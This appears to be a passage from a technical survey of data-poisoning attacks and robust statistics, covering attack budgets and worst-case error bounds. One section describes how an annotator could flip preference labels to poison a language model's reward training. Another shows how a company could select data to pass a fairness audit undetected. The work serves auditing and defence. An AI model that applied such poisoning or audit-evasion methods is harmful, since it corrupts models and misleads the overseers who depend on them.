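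Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, is the next step up in difficulty. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, studied an adversary who adds samples to maximise the loss on the clean training records. The labels of the added samples are fixed in advance, and the adversary chooses only their inputs, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The number of added samples ranged from 5% to 20% of the number of clean ones.

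They first ran a local search on eight data sets, with five random divisions of each into training and test records. They then tried to find the global maximum on one division of each, using two equivalent formulations of the problem. The direct formulation contains the S-shaped curve that turns a logistic model's score into a probability, which makes the problem hard to bound. The other removes the curve and instead defines, for each record, a quantity that is never negative and equals zero only when the score and the probability match. A single convex inequality requires these quantities to sum to at most zero, so each must be zero. The only difficult terms left are products of two unknowns, which the solver bounds by dividing their possible ranges into smaller and smaller pieces.

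In the table, the gap is the difference between the upper bound and the loss from the best attack found, as a percentage of that loss. The last column gives the smaller of the gaps from two runs of the reformulation.

| Prediction task | Accuracy lost, 5% added (points) | Accuracy lost, 20% added (points) | Gap at 5%, direct version | Gap at 5%, reformulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.4 | 9.9 | 227.1% | 62.0% |
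| Stock market direction | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Type of glass | 1.5 | 17.1 | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Type of college | 14.4 | 18.5 | 66.4% | 23.1% |
| Brand of orange juice | 3.5 | 9.3 | 55.3% | 19.9% |
| Forged banknotes | 13.2 | 28.7 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| Radar signals | 2.7 | 9.9 | 45.6% | 18.3% |
| Spam | 26.0 | 26.7 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

The solver did not prove that it had found the maximum within the one-hour limit in any of the 128 runs. The direct version never improved on a bound that Costa and colleagues could calculate from a formula without a solver. The reformulation always did, though often only slightly at larger budgets. For spam, no choice of inputs can raise the loss more than 6% above what the known attack achieves, so that attack is close to the worst possible. For breast cancer, the true worst loss could be up to 62% above the highest loss found, so the small drop in accuracy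 at 5% is weak evidence of safety.

The gaps apply to the training loss, which can behave differently from accuracy. On the spam data, the loss kept rising, from about 908 to 998, as the attacker added more samples, while accuracy hardly changed after the first 5%. The stock market model lost little accuracy because only 51.2% of its predictions were correct before the attack. All these bounds assume that the clean records stay in the file, so they don't cover an adversary who rewrites the same number of records.

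### Data that leave a linear model hard to move

An auditor can often get a rougher upper bound without a solver. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* derives one for linear classifiers, again for added samples. It commits the learner to the model fitted to clean data. With a loss that is at least 1 on every wrong prediction, the poisoned model's error rate on clean data can't exceed

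(loss of the clean model on clean data) + ε · (largest loss of the clean model on any permitted sample),

where ε is the number of added samples divided by the number of clean ones. If the clean loss is 0.05, ε is 3% and no permitted sample can have a loss above 5, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.15 = 20%. If a permitted sample could have a loss of 40, the bound would exceed 100% and give no protection.

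The first term is small when the classes are far apart and each has little spread. The second is small when the range of permitted samples is narrow in the direction the model uses to separate the classes. The researchers measured both properties on seven data sets and ran four leading attacks against a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. Each attack added 3% poisoned samples to the training data. The table gives the increase in error from the strongest attack.

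| Data set | Error before poisoning | Increase in error (points) | Class separation ÷ spread | Class separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Pictures of dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
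| Enron emails | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron emails, borderline cases removed | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Accuracy on clean data poorly predicts how far an adversary can move a model. The filtered Enron emails had the lowest error before poisoning and the largest increase, while the census records had the highest initial error and one of the smallest increases. The two ratios predict the increase much better, but the evidence is a correlation across seven data sets, two of which are versions of the same one. The census records fit the pattern only after the researchers restricted the ratios to test records that the clean model classified correctly. The attacks give only lower bounds on the possible damage.

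The researchers also tested a filter that narrows the permitted range by rejecting extreme samples. For the Enron emails, it raised the last ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, but poisoning still increased the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. The ratio of separation to spread stayed at 1.18, so the two classes overlapped as much as before.

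## Finding the smallest budget that produces a chosen result

The calculations so far give the largest shift that a given budget allows. An auditor can instead start from a result that would matter, such as a treatment effect changing sign or a company passing a fairness audit it should fail, and find the smallest budget an adversary would need to produce it. This is the critical budget for that result.

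### From a target to a cost

Suppose first that the adversary wants to turn the clean data P into one particular data set Q. The critical budget is then the optimal transport cost from P to Q. But an adversary usually wants a particular estimate and doesn't care which data produce it. For a target value r, the critical budget is

C(r) = the smallest transport cost from P to Q, over all Q with T(Q) = r.

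If a higher value would serve the adversary just as well, the condition becomes T(Q) ≥ r.

Searching over every suitable Q can reveal a much smaller budget that produces the same result. The intruder in the first example changed two records to raise the mean of 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9 from 5 to 6. Changing only the 2, to a 7, also raises it to 6.

The smallest budget, like the largest shift, depends on whether the adversary is limited by count or by distance. If values can't exceed 10, raising the mean of the five records to 7 takes two changes under a count budget, or a total distance of 10 under a distance budget. Raising the median to 7 also takes two changes but a total distance of only 4, because moving the 6 and one of the 4s up to 7 is enough.

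When the estimate is an average of some function f, the critical budget is again the solution of a linear programme. The cost becomes the quantity to minimise, and reaching the target becomes a constraint. The auditor can prove that no cheaper plan exists by choosing any price μ ≥ 0, because every plan that reaches an average of at least r costs at least

μr − (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ [μ · f(yⱼ) − cᵢⱼ].

To bring the mean to 7, the adversary must add 10 to the total. Replacing a record with a 10 adds 8, 6, 6, 4 or 1, depending on the record. The lower bound on the number of replacements is 10μ minus the sum, over all records, of any amount by which μ times the record's gain exceeds 1. At μ = 1/6, this is 10/6 − 2/6 = 4/3. The adversary therefore needs at least one and a third replacements, or two if only whole records can be replaced.

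An auditor often knows which conclusion is at stake but has only a rough idea of how many records an adversary can alter. If the critical budget is 20 records, the auditor can compare that number with how many records a given contractor or hospital supplies. The largest possible shift applies to only one budget, and the auditor still has to work out whether a shift of that size would change the conclusion.

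Here, a successful attack gives an upper bound on the critical budget, which a better search may lower. To call a result safe, the auditor needs a lower bound, like the one from μ, and a search that tries 50 changes without reversing the result doesn't provide one.

### Adding records to change a treatment effect

The calculation is simplest when each record contributes a fixed amount to the estimate. Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, uses this to audit estimates of a treatment's average effect from observational data, where treatment is not randomly assigned. The estimates come from augmented inverse-probability weighting. The analyst fits models that predict each person's outcome with and without the treatment, and another that predicts how likely the person was to receive it. Each record's score starts as the difference between the two predicted outcomes.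 The analyst then corrects it with the prediction error for the option the person received, divided by the probability of that option. If someone with a 2% chance of treatment received it, the error is multiplied by 50. The estimated effect is the average score.

Statisticians value this method because its estimates approach the true effect in large samples if either the outcome models or the treatment model is correct. A few well-chosen records can still distort the estimate. If a file of 98 records gives an estimated effect of 0.5, adding two records with scores of −24.5 brings the estimate to zero.

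Kim's adversary can only add records, and it has to pick them from a catalogue of plausible ones that the analyst draws up in advance. There are limits on how many can come from one person's profile, one contributor, one site and the whole network. If the models stay as they were, adding k records to n moves the estimate by

Σ (score − clean estimate) / (n + k), summed over the added records.

The auditor sorts the candidates by score and goes down the list, accepting each one the limits allow. Kim proves that for every k, the first k accepted records cause the largest possible movement, provided the limits are nested (for example, each contributor belongs to one site). One pass gives the whole curve of movement against budget, and the critical budget for any threshold is the smallest budget at which the curve reaches it.

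In practice, an analyst would refit the models to the enlarged file, which absorbs part of the change. In a small example of Kim's, the estimate turned negative after two additions with the models fixed, but only after four with a full reanalysis. The gap between fixed and refitted results grows with the budget. In one set of simulations with 1,500 records and a true effect of 0.5, raising the budget from 0.5% to 5% increased the shift in the estimate from 0.57 to 2.25 with the models fixed, but only from 0.35 to 0.51 after refitting. An auditor who relies on the fixed-model curve may therefore report a critical budget that is far too small.

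Kim also derives a guaranteed limit on how far the estimate can move after refitting when the estimator caps the weights. The limit held in all 750 tests, but in every setting it was typically more than 10,000 times the actual movement, so it is too loose to give a useful lower bound on the critical budget.

An adversary needs fewer poisoned records to produce a given result when treated and untreated people are less alike. Adding 15 poisoned records to the 1,500 lowered the estimate by a median of 0.11 when the two groups were much alike, 0.41 when they were moderately different and 1.76 when they were very different. Fifteen plausible records chosen at random typically moved it by no more than 0.001.

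Kim also audited a study of 1,566 people in which quitting smoking appeared to add 3.40 kg to a person's weight over ten years, with a standard error of 0.44 kg. Adding 16 records lowered the estimate by 1.34 kg or raised it by 1.48 kg. A budget of 5%, or about 78 records, lowered it by 3.36 kg to 0.04 kg, so these attacks need slightly more than 5% to reverse its sign. A reader might lose confidence in the effect sooner, once the 95% confidence interval includes zero. If the standard error stays the same, that takes a fall of about 2.54 kg. The attacks lowered the estimate by 2.02 kg at 2%, so the critical budget for this weaker result is between 2% and 5%, or lower if a better attack exists.

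Limits on each source reduced the damage only slightly. In simulated networks of 1,600 records, an adversary who could add 80 records, with at most one for each profile, lowered the estimate by 0.605. Kim then allowed at most 32 additions, with no more than four from a site and one from a contributor, and the estimate still fell by 0.552, about nine-tenths as much.

Kim's problem is to select records to add, which isn't strictly a transport problem. An auditor can express it as one by starting with blank records and capping how much mass can move into each group. But the distance from a blank record to a real one has no meaning, so the geometry of transport adds nothing. A transport plan could also add fractions of a record, whereas Kim's sorting method gives exact answers in whole records.

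### Steering a posterior by deleting and repeating records

A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, the prior, and uses the data to update it to another distribution, the posterior. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, consider an adversary who can only delete genuine records or repeat them. If wᵢ is the number of copies of record i in the altered file, a budget of B changes means that

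Σ |wᵢ − 1| ≤ B,

and a second limit caps the number of copies of any one record. The adversary chooses a target posterior and tries to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, between the target and the posterior from the altered file. To find a critical budget, the auditor raises B until the conclusion changes. The problem would be convex if the adversary could use fractional copies. With whole copies it is hard to solve exactly, so the budgets that Carreau and colleagues report are upper bounds.

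These budgets can be tiny. Carreau and colleagues reanalysed a randomised trial of microcredit with 16,560 businesses in Mexico. On the clean data, the posterior mean of the effect on profits was −4.71, and the 95% credible interval (the range that holds the effect with 95% probability) included zero. After 20 deletions and repetitions, 0.12% of the data, the mean was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, which a policymaker would read as evidence that microcredit raises profits. The estimated spread of profits also changed substantially, which suggests that some altered records were extreme and that checking the spread might have revealed the tampering.

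The critical budget also depends on how much of the result the adversary wants to control. Carreau and colleagues' method requires a complete target posterior, including the parts the adversary doesn't care about. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a measure that can be restricted to chosen averages. They simulated a regression with 200 records and two strongly correlated predictors, and tried to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. With 100 changes, they reached 0 when only that coefficient mattered, but got no further than about 0.5 when the target also fixed the rest of the posterior. Targeting only the first coefficient also moved the other from about −0.8 to 0.7. An adversary who must avoid such side effects needs a larger budget.

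An experiment with 152 soil samples from the banks of the Meuse river shows how much an upper bound on the smallest budget can depend on the search method. Zinc levels were higher at frequently flooded sites, with a posterior mean of 0.42 for the effect and a credible interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Naveiro and colleagues' two best search methods almost removed the effect by deleting 20 samples. In one of these runs, the mean fell to 0.05 and the interval widened to between −0.21 and 0.30. Another method needed 30 deletions, and the simplest one failed even with 40. An auditor who used only the simplest method might have concluded that the finding would hold even without a quarter of the data.

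An adversary can also target a decision. Naveiro and colleagues used a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 Minnesota homes. In their example, a regulator must either order work costing 2,000 on a new home or accept the expected health cost of doing nothing, which is about 2,188 when estimated from the clean data. Deleting seven homes from the survey lowered that estimate to 1,976, so the regulator would no longer order the work. None of the seven was in the new home's county, but deleting them still changed the estimate because the model shares information between counties. The researchers chose this county because the original decision was fairly close, so seven is not a typical number of deletions for the survey.

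Naveiro and colleagues point out that the same calculation can serve as a robustness check when nobody suspects an attack. Statisticians already ask how few observations they would have to drop to change a conclusion.

These methods reweight records and are not strictly transport. A posterior depends on the number of records as well as their proportions, and treating the methods as transport between empirical distributions would discard that number. If an adversary duplicates every record, the empirical distribution stays the same and the transport cost is zero. But the analyst appears to have twice as much evidence, and in a large file the credible intervals shrink by about 30%.

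### Flipping preference labels

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model, which scores answers, to people's choices between pairs of answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) examines how few choices a dishonest annotator would have to reverse to obtain a particular reward model. The annotator can't change the text of the answers.

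Suppose there are N comparisons and the reward model gives a weight to each of n features of an answer. Let θᵢ be the probability that annotators prefer the first answer in comparison i, and let φᵢ be the list of differences between the two answers' features. If training changes only the weights, the fitted model depends on the labels only through the n sums in Σ φᵢθᵢ, one for each feature. Any two sets of labels with the same sums produce the same reward model. Given target labels θ*, the cheapest equivalent labels θ′ therefore

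minimise Σ |θ′ᵢ − θᵢ|, with Σ φᵢθ′ᵢ = Σ φᵢθ*ᵢ and every θ′ᵢ between 0 and 1.

Finding the critical budget, the smallest that produces a chosen result, is a linear programme. In an example with four comparisons and a single feature, the differences are 1, 1, 1 and 3, and annotators preferred the first answer every time. Reversing the first three labels lowers the sum from 6 to 0 and makes the reward model indifferent to the feature. Reversing only the fourth has the same effect, so the critical budget is at most one flip.

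Kusaka and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Take the label changes that lead to the target labels and keep only the part that affects the fitted model (formally, project them onto the rows of the feature matrix). If this part is p₁, …, p_N, the least possible cost is at least

Σ pᵢ² / (largest |pᵢ|).

In the four-comparison example, p is (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.75), so the lower bound is 0.75/0.75 = 1, and the adversary needs at least one flip. The two bounds are rarely equal, as they are here. In tests on synthetic data, the lower bound and a simple estimate of the required budget differed by a factor of three to four.

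The method can reduce the number of flipped labels only when there are more comparisons than features, and in the synthetic tests it did so once there were about five times as many. Kusaka and colleagues then started from an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a language model's answers longer. On a data set of 160,800 comparisons, their method used 20% to 30% fewer flips, depending on the model. On one of 73,907 it used 8% to 13% fewer, and on a much smaller one it made no reduction. Some of the larger reductions came with a weaker effect. For the smallest model on the largest data set, the average increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. In these experiments the researchers trained the whole language model, so its features could change, but the calculation assumes they are fixed.

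Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyse a simplified version with fixed features and show that flipping a label changes the gradient of the training loss by an amount that does not depend on the model's current parameters. The learner settles on a target model only if the flips cancel the gradient that the clean data produce there. If G is the size of that gradient and β is a setting that scales the loss, each flip can cancel at most 2β, so an exact attack needs at least G/(2β) flips.

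Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, but this lower bound requires no search. It also suggests that the attack here depends on the share of labels flipped, whereas the backdoor experiments depended on a fixed number of documents. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so doubling the data with similar comparisons roughly doubles both G and the number of flips required.

Yang and colleagues obtain a stronger bound when the flips push in different directions and so can't add up fully. Let L be the largest effect of a single flip and s the greatest similarity between the directions of any two effects, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No K flips can cancel the gradient if

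G² > L² · (K + s · K · (K − 1)).

With L = 1, s = 0.1 and G = 4.4, the attack needs at least five flips based on sizes alone. The stronger condition raises this minimum to 11, because with ten flips its right-hand side is 19, which is less than 4.4², or about 19.4. If the fixed-feature model is a good approximation, a developer could use such a bound to decide how many labels to leave to one annotator.

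Yang and colleagues tested their search methods on the Stanford Human Preferences data set. They chose some flips, calculated the target those flips would produce, and tried to recover the flips from that target. In one test they recovered all 7 flips among 50 comparisons. These tests check the search but don't show how many flips a realistic target would need.

Neither group describes label flipping as transport, but the annotator is the label-changing adversary discussed earlier. With a cost of 1 per flip, |θ′ᵢ − θᵢ| is exactly the transport cost between the old and new label distributions for one comparison. The main difficulty is that Kusaka and colleagues' linear programme can reverse a fraction of a label, such as 30%, which is possible only if several people judge the same comparison. If each comparison has only one judgement, the fractions must be rounded, which changed the attack's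 effect by about 10% in their larger synthetic tests.

### Passing a fairness audit

Fairness audits are a case of transport in the strict sense. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that chooses which part of its data to show an auditor. The auditor estimates the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower of two groups' rates of favourable decisions divided by the higher. Regulators often require a ratio of at least 0.8. A supervisory authority with access to the full data can test whether the sample is representative, so the company looks for the distribution that meets the threshold while staying as close as possible to the full data.

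Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 30 people in the first and 60 in the second received a favourable decision. The ratio of the favourable rates is 0.5. If the company can falsify only the decisions, it can reach 0.8 with the fewest changes by turning 18 refusals in the first group into favourable decisions, which makes the ratio 48/60. The critical budget is therefore 18 records out of 200, a total variation distance of 9%. As long as the group sizes stay fixed, the condition on the ratio is linear in the transport plan, so the auditor can find this minimum with a linear programme.

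The smallest change needed depends on how the authority measures distance. Lafargue and colleagues compared several approaches on a sample of US census records with an initial ratio of 0.30. The table shows how much each approach changed the sample to raise the ratio to 0.8.

| Approach | Wasserstein distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Alter people's details | 0.08 to 0.13 | infinite |
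| Falsify only group membership or decisions | 0.05 | infinite |
| Replace some people with other real people | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Give real people different weights | 0.28 to 0.35 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The divergence is infinite whenever the submitted data contain a record that isn't in the full data. Falsifying decisions has the lowest transport cost, but an authority can detect it by looking up the records, so transport cost alone is a poor guide to what will escape notice. Replacing people with other real people avoids this problem, still has a low transport cost, and was the most successful approach overall.

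Lafargue and colleagues then applied seven statistical tests to samples of 10% or 20% of the full data. The tests used the Wasserstein distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and two other measures of difference. The researchers counted a sample as detected if it failed any test at the 95% confidence level. The table gives the highest ratio that escaped detection.

| Data set | Ratio in full data | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
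|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The company could reach 0.8 undetected on three of the seven data sets. Two of them started fairly close to the threshold. The third, the bank data, started further away, but only about 1% of its records are positive cases, so changing a few records altered the ratio greatly. A ratio far below the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee a large critical budget.

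Larger samples left less room for manipulation in every data set. Chance differences between an honest sample and the full data shrink as the sample grows, so the tests can detect smaller discrepancies. Using several tests also helps, but raises the risk of false alarms. With seven tests that each wrongly reject 5% of honest samples, up to 35% of honest samples could fail at least one.

The transport calculation finds the closest distribution that passes, but the company submits a finite sample from that distribution and can redraw until a sample passes every test. The ratios in the table come from repeated random draws, so a company that made more attempts might do better. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors not let the company choose the sample, but this protects the audit only if the company also can't rewrite the full data.

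## Finding the error that no learner can avoid

The shifts calculated so far are for particular estimates, such as a mean, a slope or a posterior. A defender can choose a different learner, and needs to know how much any choice could help. That depends on the error, the gap between the estimate and the truth, as well as the shift. A learner that ignores the data and always answers 5 has zero shift, but its error can be arbitrarily large.

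### Merging two clean distributions

Suppose the clean data come from one of two distributions, P₁ or P₂, with true values θ₁ and θ₂. Suppose also that the adversary can afford to turn either of them into the same third distribution, Q. The learner then receives a sample from Q in both cases. Nothing in the sample depends on which case is real, so the learner has to give the same answer, t, in both. The distances from t to θ₁ and from t to θ₂ add up to at least the gap between θ₁ and θ₂, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. If t varies with the sample, the same holds for the average distances. No learner can therefore guarantee an average error below

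|θ₁ − θ₂| / 2.

The bound is strongest for the pair with the largest gap among those the adversary can merge. Chao and Dobriban call this gap the midpoint modulus of continuity.

When a learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an adversary who can rewrite 5% of the data can make two means about 0.25 apart indistinguishable. The best Q is an equal mixture of the two normal distributions. Turning either one into Q requires moving mass equal to half the total variation distance between them, so 5% is enough if that distance is at most 10%. For two means a distance g apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(g/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. It reaches 10% at g = 0.251, so every learner has a worst-case error of at least half that gap, or about 0.126.

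If the adversary has a distance budget of 0.05 instead, it can slide each distribution 0.05 towards the other. This merges two means 0.10 apart and forces an error of 0.05. The adversary can't merge means that are further apart, because a mean never moves further than the average distance the mass travels.

An adversary with both budgets can first shift the distributions and then rewrite 5% of the data. This makes two distributions with means 0.351 apart indistinguishable and forces an error of 0.176, the sum of the errors each budget forces alone. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) studies a strong version of this combined adversary.

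The bound is larger when the adversary can alter the data in both cases. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2024), in *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*, use a simpler argument in which the adversary leaves P₁ alone and turns P₂ into it. This shows how the error scales, but in the normal example with 5% rewritten it gives a bound of only 0.063, half the bound when the adversary turns both P₁ and P₂ into a distribution between them.

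### Why more data does not help

Sampling error shrinks as a file grows because a larger sample gives a more accurate estimate of the distribution it came from, which here is Q. Infinitely many records would determine Q exactly, but not whether the adversary had started from P₁ or P₂.

The standard error of the mean of n such normal records is 1/√n, which falls to 0.05 at 400 records. In a larger file, an adversary with a distance budget of 0.05 can cause more error than random sampling does, and collecting more data of the same quality helps little.

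This assumes that the adversary's budget grows in proportion to the file. If the adversary can rewrite only 50 records regardless of the file's size, enlarging the file from 1,000 records to 10,000 cuts the unavoidable error from 0.126 to about 0.013.

In a small file, the adversary doesn't have to merge the distributions completely. It only has to bring them close enough that a sample of that size rarely distinguishes them. Chao and Dobriban adapt a classical bound to this situation. If v is the total variation distance between the two possible distributions of the whole poisoned sample, no learner can guarantee an average squared error below

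(gap / 2)² · (1 − v) / 2.

For 100 normal records and a distance budget of 0.05, the best gap is about 0.28. The adversary closes 0.10 of it, which leaves v at 0.63 and gives a bound of 0.06 on the root-mean-square error. The true minimum is considerably higher, because two distributions can't capture all of the learner's uncertainty.

### Exact answers under a distance budget

Chao and Dobriban calculate the true minimum for several problems. Their budget ε limits the Wasserstein distance with p = 2, so it caps the root-mean-square distance that a record moves. They distinguish adversaries by how far they can coordinate their changes:

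- **Independent contamination.** The adversary picks one altered distribution within ε of the clean one, and the records are independent draws from it.
- **Joint contamination.** Each record's distribution must still be within ε of the clean one, but the change to one record may depend on all the others.

The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case average squared error that any learner can achieve. For the mean of n records with a standard deviation of at most σ, it is

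(ε + σ/√n)² under joint contamination, and
ε² + σ²/(n − 1) under independent contamination,

where the second formula applies once ε exceeds σ/(n − 1). The ordinary sample mean achieves both. The table gives the square roots of these risks for σ = 1 and ε = 0.05.

| Records | No adversary | Independent contamination | Joint contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.150 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.060 |
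| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.051 |

Both adversary columns approach 0.05, the error from the two-distribution argument. Coordination makes a noticeable difference only while sampling error is still large.

The worst joint attack enlarges the error that the clean sample mean already has. With 100 records, the adversary shifts every record in the direction of that error, by half its size. If the clean mean is 0.08 too high, every record goes up by 0.04. The clean mean's typical error is 0.1, so the typical shift is 0.05, which equals the budget.

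For normal data, no learner can undo this attack, because it moves all the records by the same amount. The differences between records don't change, so they contain no trace of the attack. The learner has only the poisoned mean to go on, which varies around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it knows only as much about the true mean as an analyst with 44 clean records. The sample mean also can't do worse than 0.15, because its error is the clean error plus the average move, and their root-mean-square sizes add up to at most 0.1 + 0.05.

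An independent adversary can't react to the sample. If its budget is above the threshold, which is about 0.01 for 100 records, it mostly pushes every record in the same direction, chosen at random so that the learner can't subtract the push. Below the threshold, it does more harm by spreading the records away from the true mean, which makes the data noisier.

### Regression, and a case where the mean is not best

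Chao and Dobriban prove a similar result for linear regression when the inputs are fixed and the adversary alters only the labels, by a root-mean-square amount of at most ε. With k coefficients and label noise of standard deviation σ, the minimax risk for predictions at the file's own inputs is

(ε + σ√(k/n))²,

and ordinary least squares achieves it. With 1,000 records, 10 coefficients, σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the root-mean-square prediction error is again 0.15, of which 0.1 comes from sampling. The worst attack pushes the labels further in whatever direction the fitted values were already wrong.

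For the coefficients themselves, least squares has a worst-case error within a factor of two of the best possible. The earlier line through the origin, with inputs 1, 2 and 3, shows why some error is unavoidable. If two such lines have slopes that differ by 0.535, their labels differ by 0.535, 1.069 and 1.604. The adversary can make the two sets of labels identical by moving each halfway toward the other. The squares of the moves in each set add up to 1, which was the total squared budget when the same label changes shifted the least-squares slope by 0.267. No learner can tell from the identical labels which slope is correct, so the defender can't bring the worst-case error below 0.267 here by replacing least squares.

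Least squares and the sample mean are not always the best choice under a distance budget. Suppose the learner knows that the data are uniform over an interval of length 1 and must estimate its centre. On clean data, the best estimate is the midpoint between the smallest and largest records. With 100 records, its root-mean-square error is 0.007, compared with 0.029 for the sample mean. But the midpoint depends on only two records, and a joint adversary can use its whole budget to move them. Chao and Dobriban's bounds favour the midpoint for budgets below about 0.0024 and the mean above that. The bounds don't settle which estimate is best at intermediate budgets, where another may beat both.

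### Estimating a density

A harder task is to estimate the density at a chosen point, meaning how thickly the data lie around it. Some assumption about smoothness is necessary even without an adversary, since a density that oscillates fast enough could take any value at one point. Let s measure the smoothness, d the number of dimensions and p the power in the Wasserstein distance. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, gives the minimax squared error under independent contamination, up to constant factors:

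max{ n^(−2s/(2s + d)), ε^(2s/(s + 1 + d/p)) }.

The first term is the usual sampling error and the second comes from the adversary. In one dimension, with s = 2 and p = 2, they are n^(−4/5) and ε^(8/7). Halving the budget cuts the adversary's term only to about 45%, whereas for a mean, where that term is ε², it would cut it to a quarter.

Densities are more vulnerable because the adversary only has to disturb the data near one point. It can make a density with a small bump there indistinguishable from one with a small dip. When p = 2, carrying a little mass right across the bump counts as a larger shift than moving all of the nearby mass a tiny distance. The exponent in the formula comes from using the smaller shift.

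Chao and Dobriban's 2023 bounds placed the adversary's term between ε^(8/5) and ε in this case. They suspected the upper bound was correct, but the true rate matches neither. Dobriban found it with OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which suggested measuring the transport cost along a continuous path from one density to the other. The model also gave wrong references and skipped steps that took days to fill in.

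The kernel density estimator, a standard method, still achieves the best rate under contamination. It averages over the records near the chosen point, and the width of that neighbourhood is called the bandwidth. The learner has to widen the bandwidth once the adversary's term exceeds the sampling term. In the one-dimensional case, this happens when ε is of the order of n^(−0.7), or about 0.0016 for 10,000 records if the constants are close to 1.

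### Why the mean can be both optimal and useless

Chao and Dobriban prove that no estimator beats the mean under their limit on the adversary. Classical robust statisticians advise against the mean because, under a different limit, a single outlier can ruin it. The table compares the unavoidable error with the largest shifts of the mean and the median, calculated as before, for a very large normal sample with a standard deviation of 1.

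| Budget | Unavoidable error | Largest shift in the mean | Largest shift in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of records rewritten | 0.126 | unlimited | 0.126 |
| Average distance of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Moving a sample farther uses more of the adversary's budget only when the budget limits distance. In each row, the largest shift in one of the two estimates equals the unavoidable error, so no learner can guarantee a smaller error in a large sample. The other estimate does much worse.

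The mean can therefore be "minimax optimal" and still be vulnerable to an adversary who can rewrite even one record. Minimax optimality means that no other learner has a smaller worst-case error, not that this error is small.

The unavoidable error also depends on what the learner may assume about the clean data, much more so under a count budget. Suppose the clean data are known only to have a standard deviation of at most 1. Two possible distributions each have 90% of their mass at 0, with the other 10% at 3.33 in one and at −3.33 in the other. By rewriting 5% of the data, the adversary can turn either into a distribution with 5% at each extreme. The two original means are 0.667 apart, so the unavoidable error is 0.333, compared with 0.126 when the data are known to be normal.

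The relative difference grows as the budget shrinks. If the adversary can rewrite only 0.05% of the data, the forced error is about 0.001 for normal data but 0.032 under the weaker assumption. For a small share η, the error under the weaker assumption is proportional to σ√η. *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R* proves that an existing estimator by Lee and Valiant achieves this order of error. Under a distance budget, the weaker assumption doesn't increase the forced error in a large sample, because the limit on the mean's shift doesn't depend on the shape of the data.

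*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes a general result for classical contamination that has the same structure as the density formula. The minimax rate is the larger of the rate for clean data and the modulus of continuity. The modulus is the largest gap between the true values for two clean distributions whose distance from each other is within the budget.

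### Leaving part of the mass unmatched

Some learners, such as image generators, have to recover the whole distribution of the clean data. Nietert and colleagues study this task when an adversary may rewrite a share η of the samples, and they measure the error by the Wasserstein distance between the learner's estimate and the true distribution.

The count budget and the distance-based error are poorly matched, because the budget limits how many samples an intruder changes but not how far each one moves. If an intruder changes the 9 in the file 2, 4, 4, 6, 9 to 1,000, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new files with p = 1 is 991/5, or 198.2. The distance must account for all the mass, so a single outlier dominates the result. If a learner chose the plausible distribution closest to the poisoned file, that outlier would pull its estimate far away.

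Partial transport removes this requirement by leaving a share η of the mass on each side unmatched. With η = 1/5, the plan can leave out the 9 in one file and the 1,000 in the other, so the partial distance between the files is 0. The ordinary distance from the poisoned file to a candidate file of 3, 5, 5, 7 and 10 is 198.8. The partial distance is 0.8, because the plan drops the 1,000 and the 10 and moves each of the other four values by 1. Nietert and colleagues prove that the partial distance equals the smallest ordinary distance that can be reached by rewriting a share η of one distribution.

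Standard transport software can calculate the partial distance. The user gives each side a dummy location with mass η, treats the distance between a real location and a dummy one as zero, and forbids moves between the two dummies.

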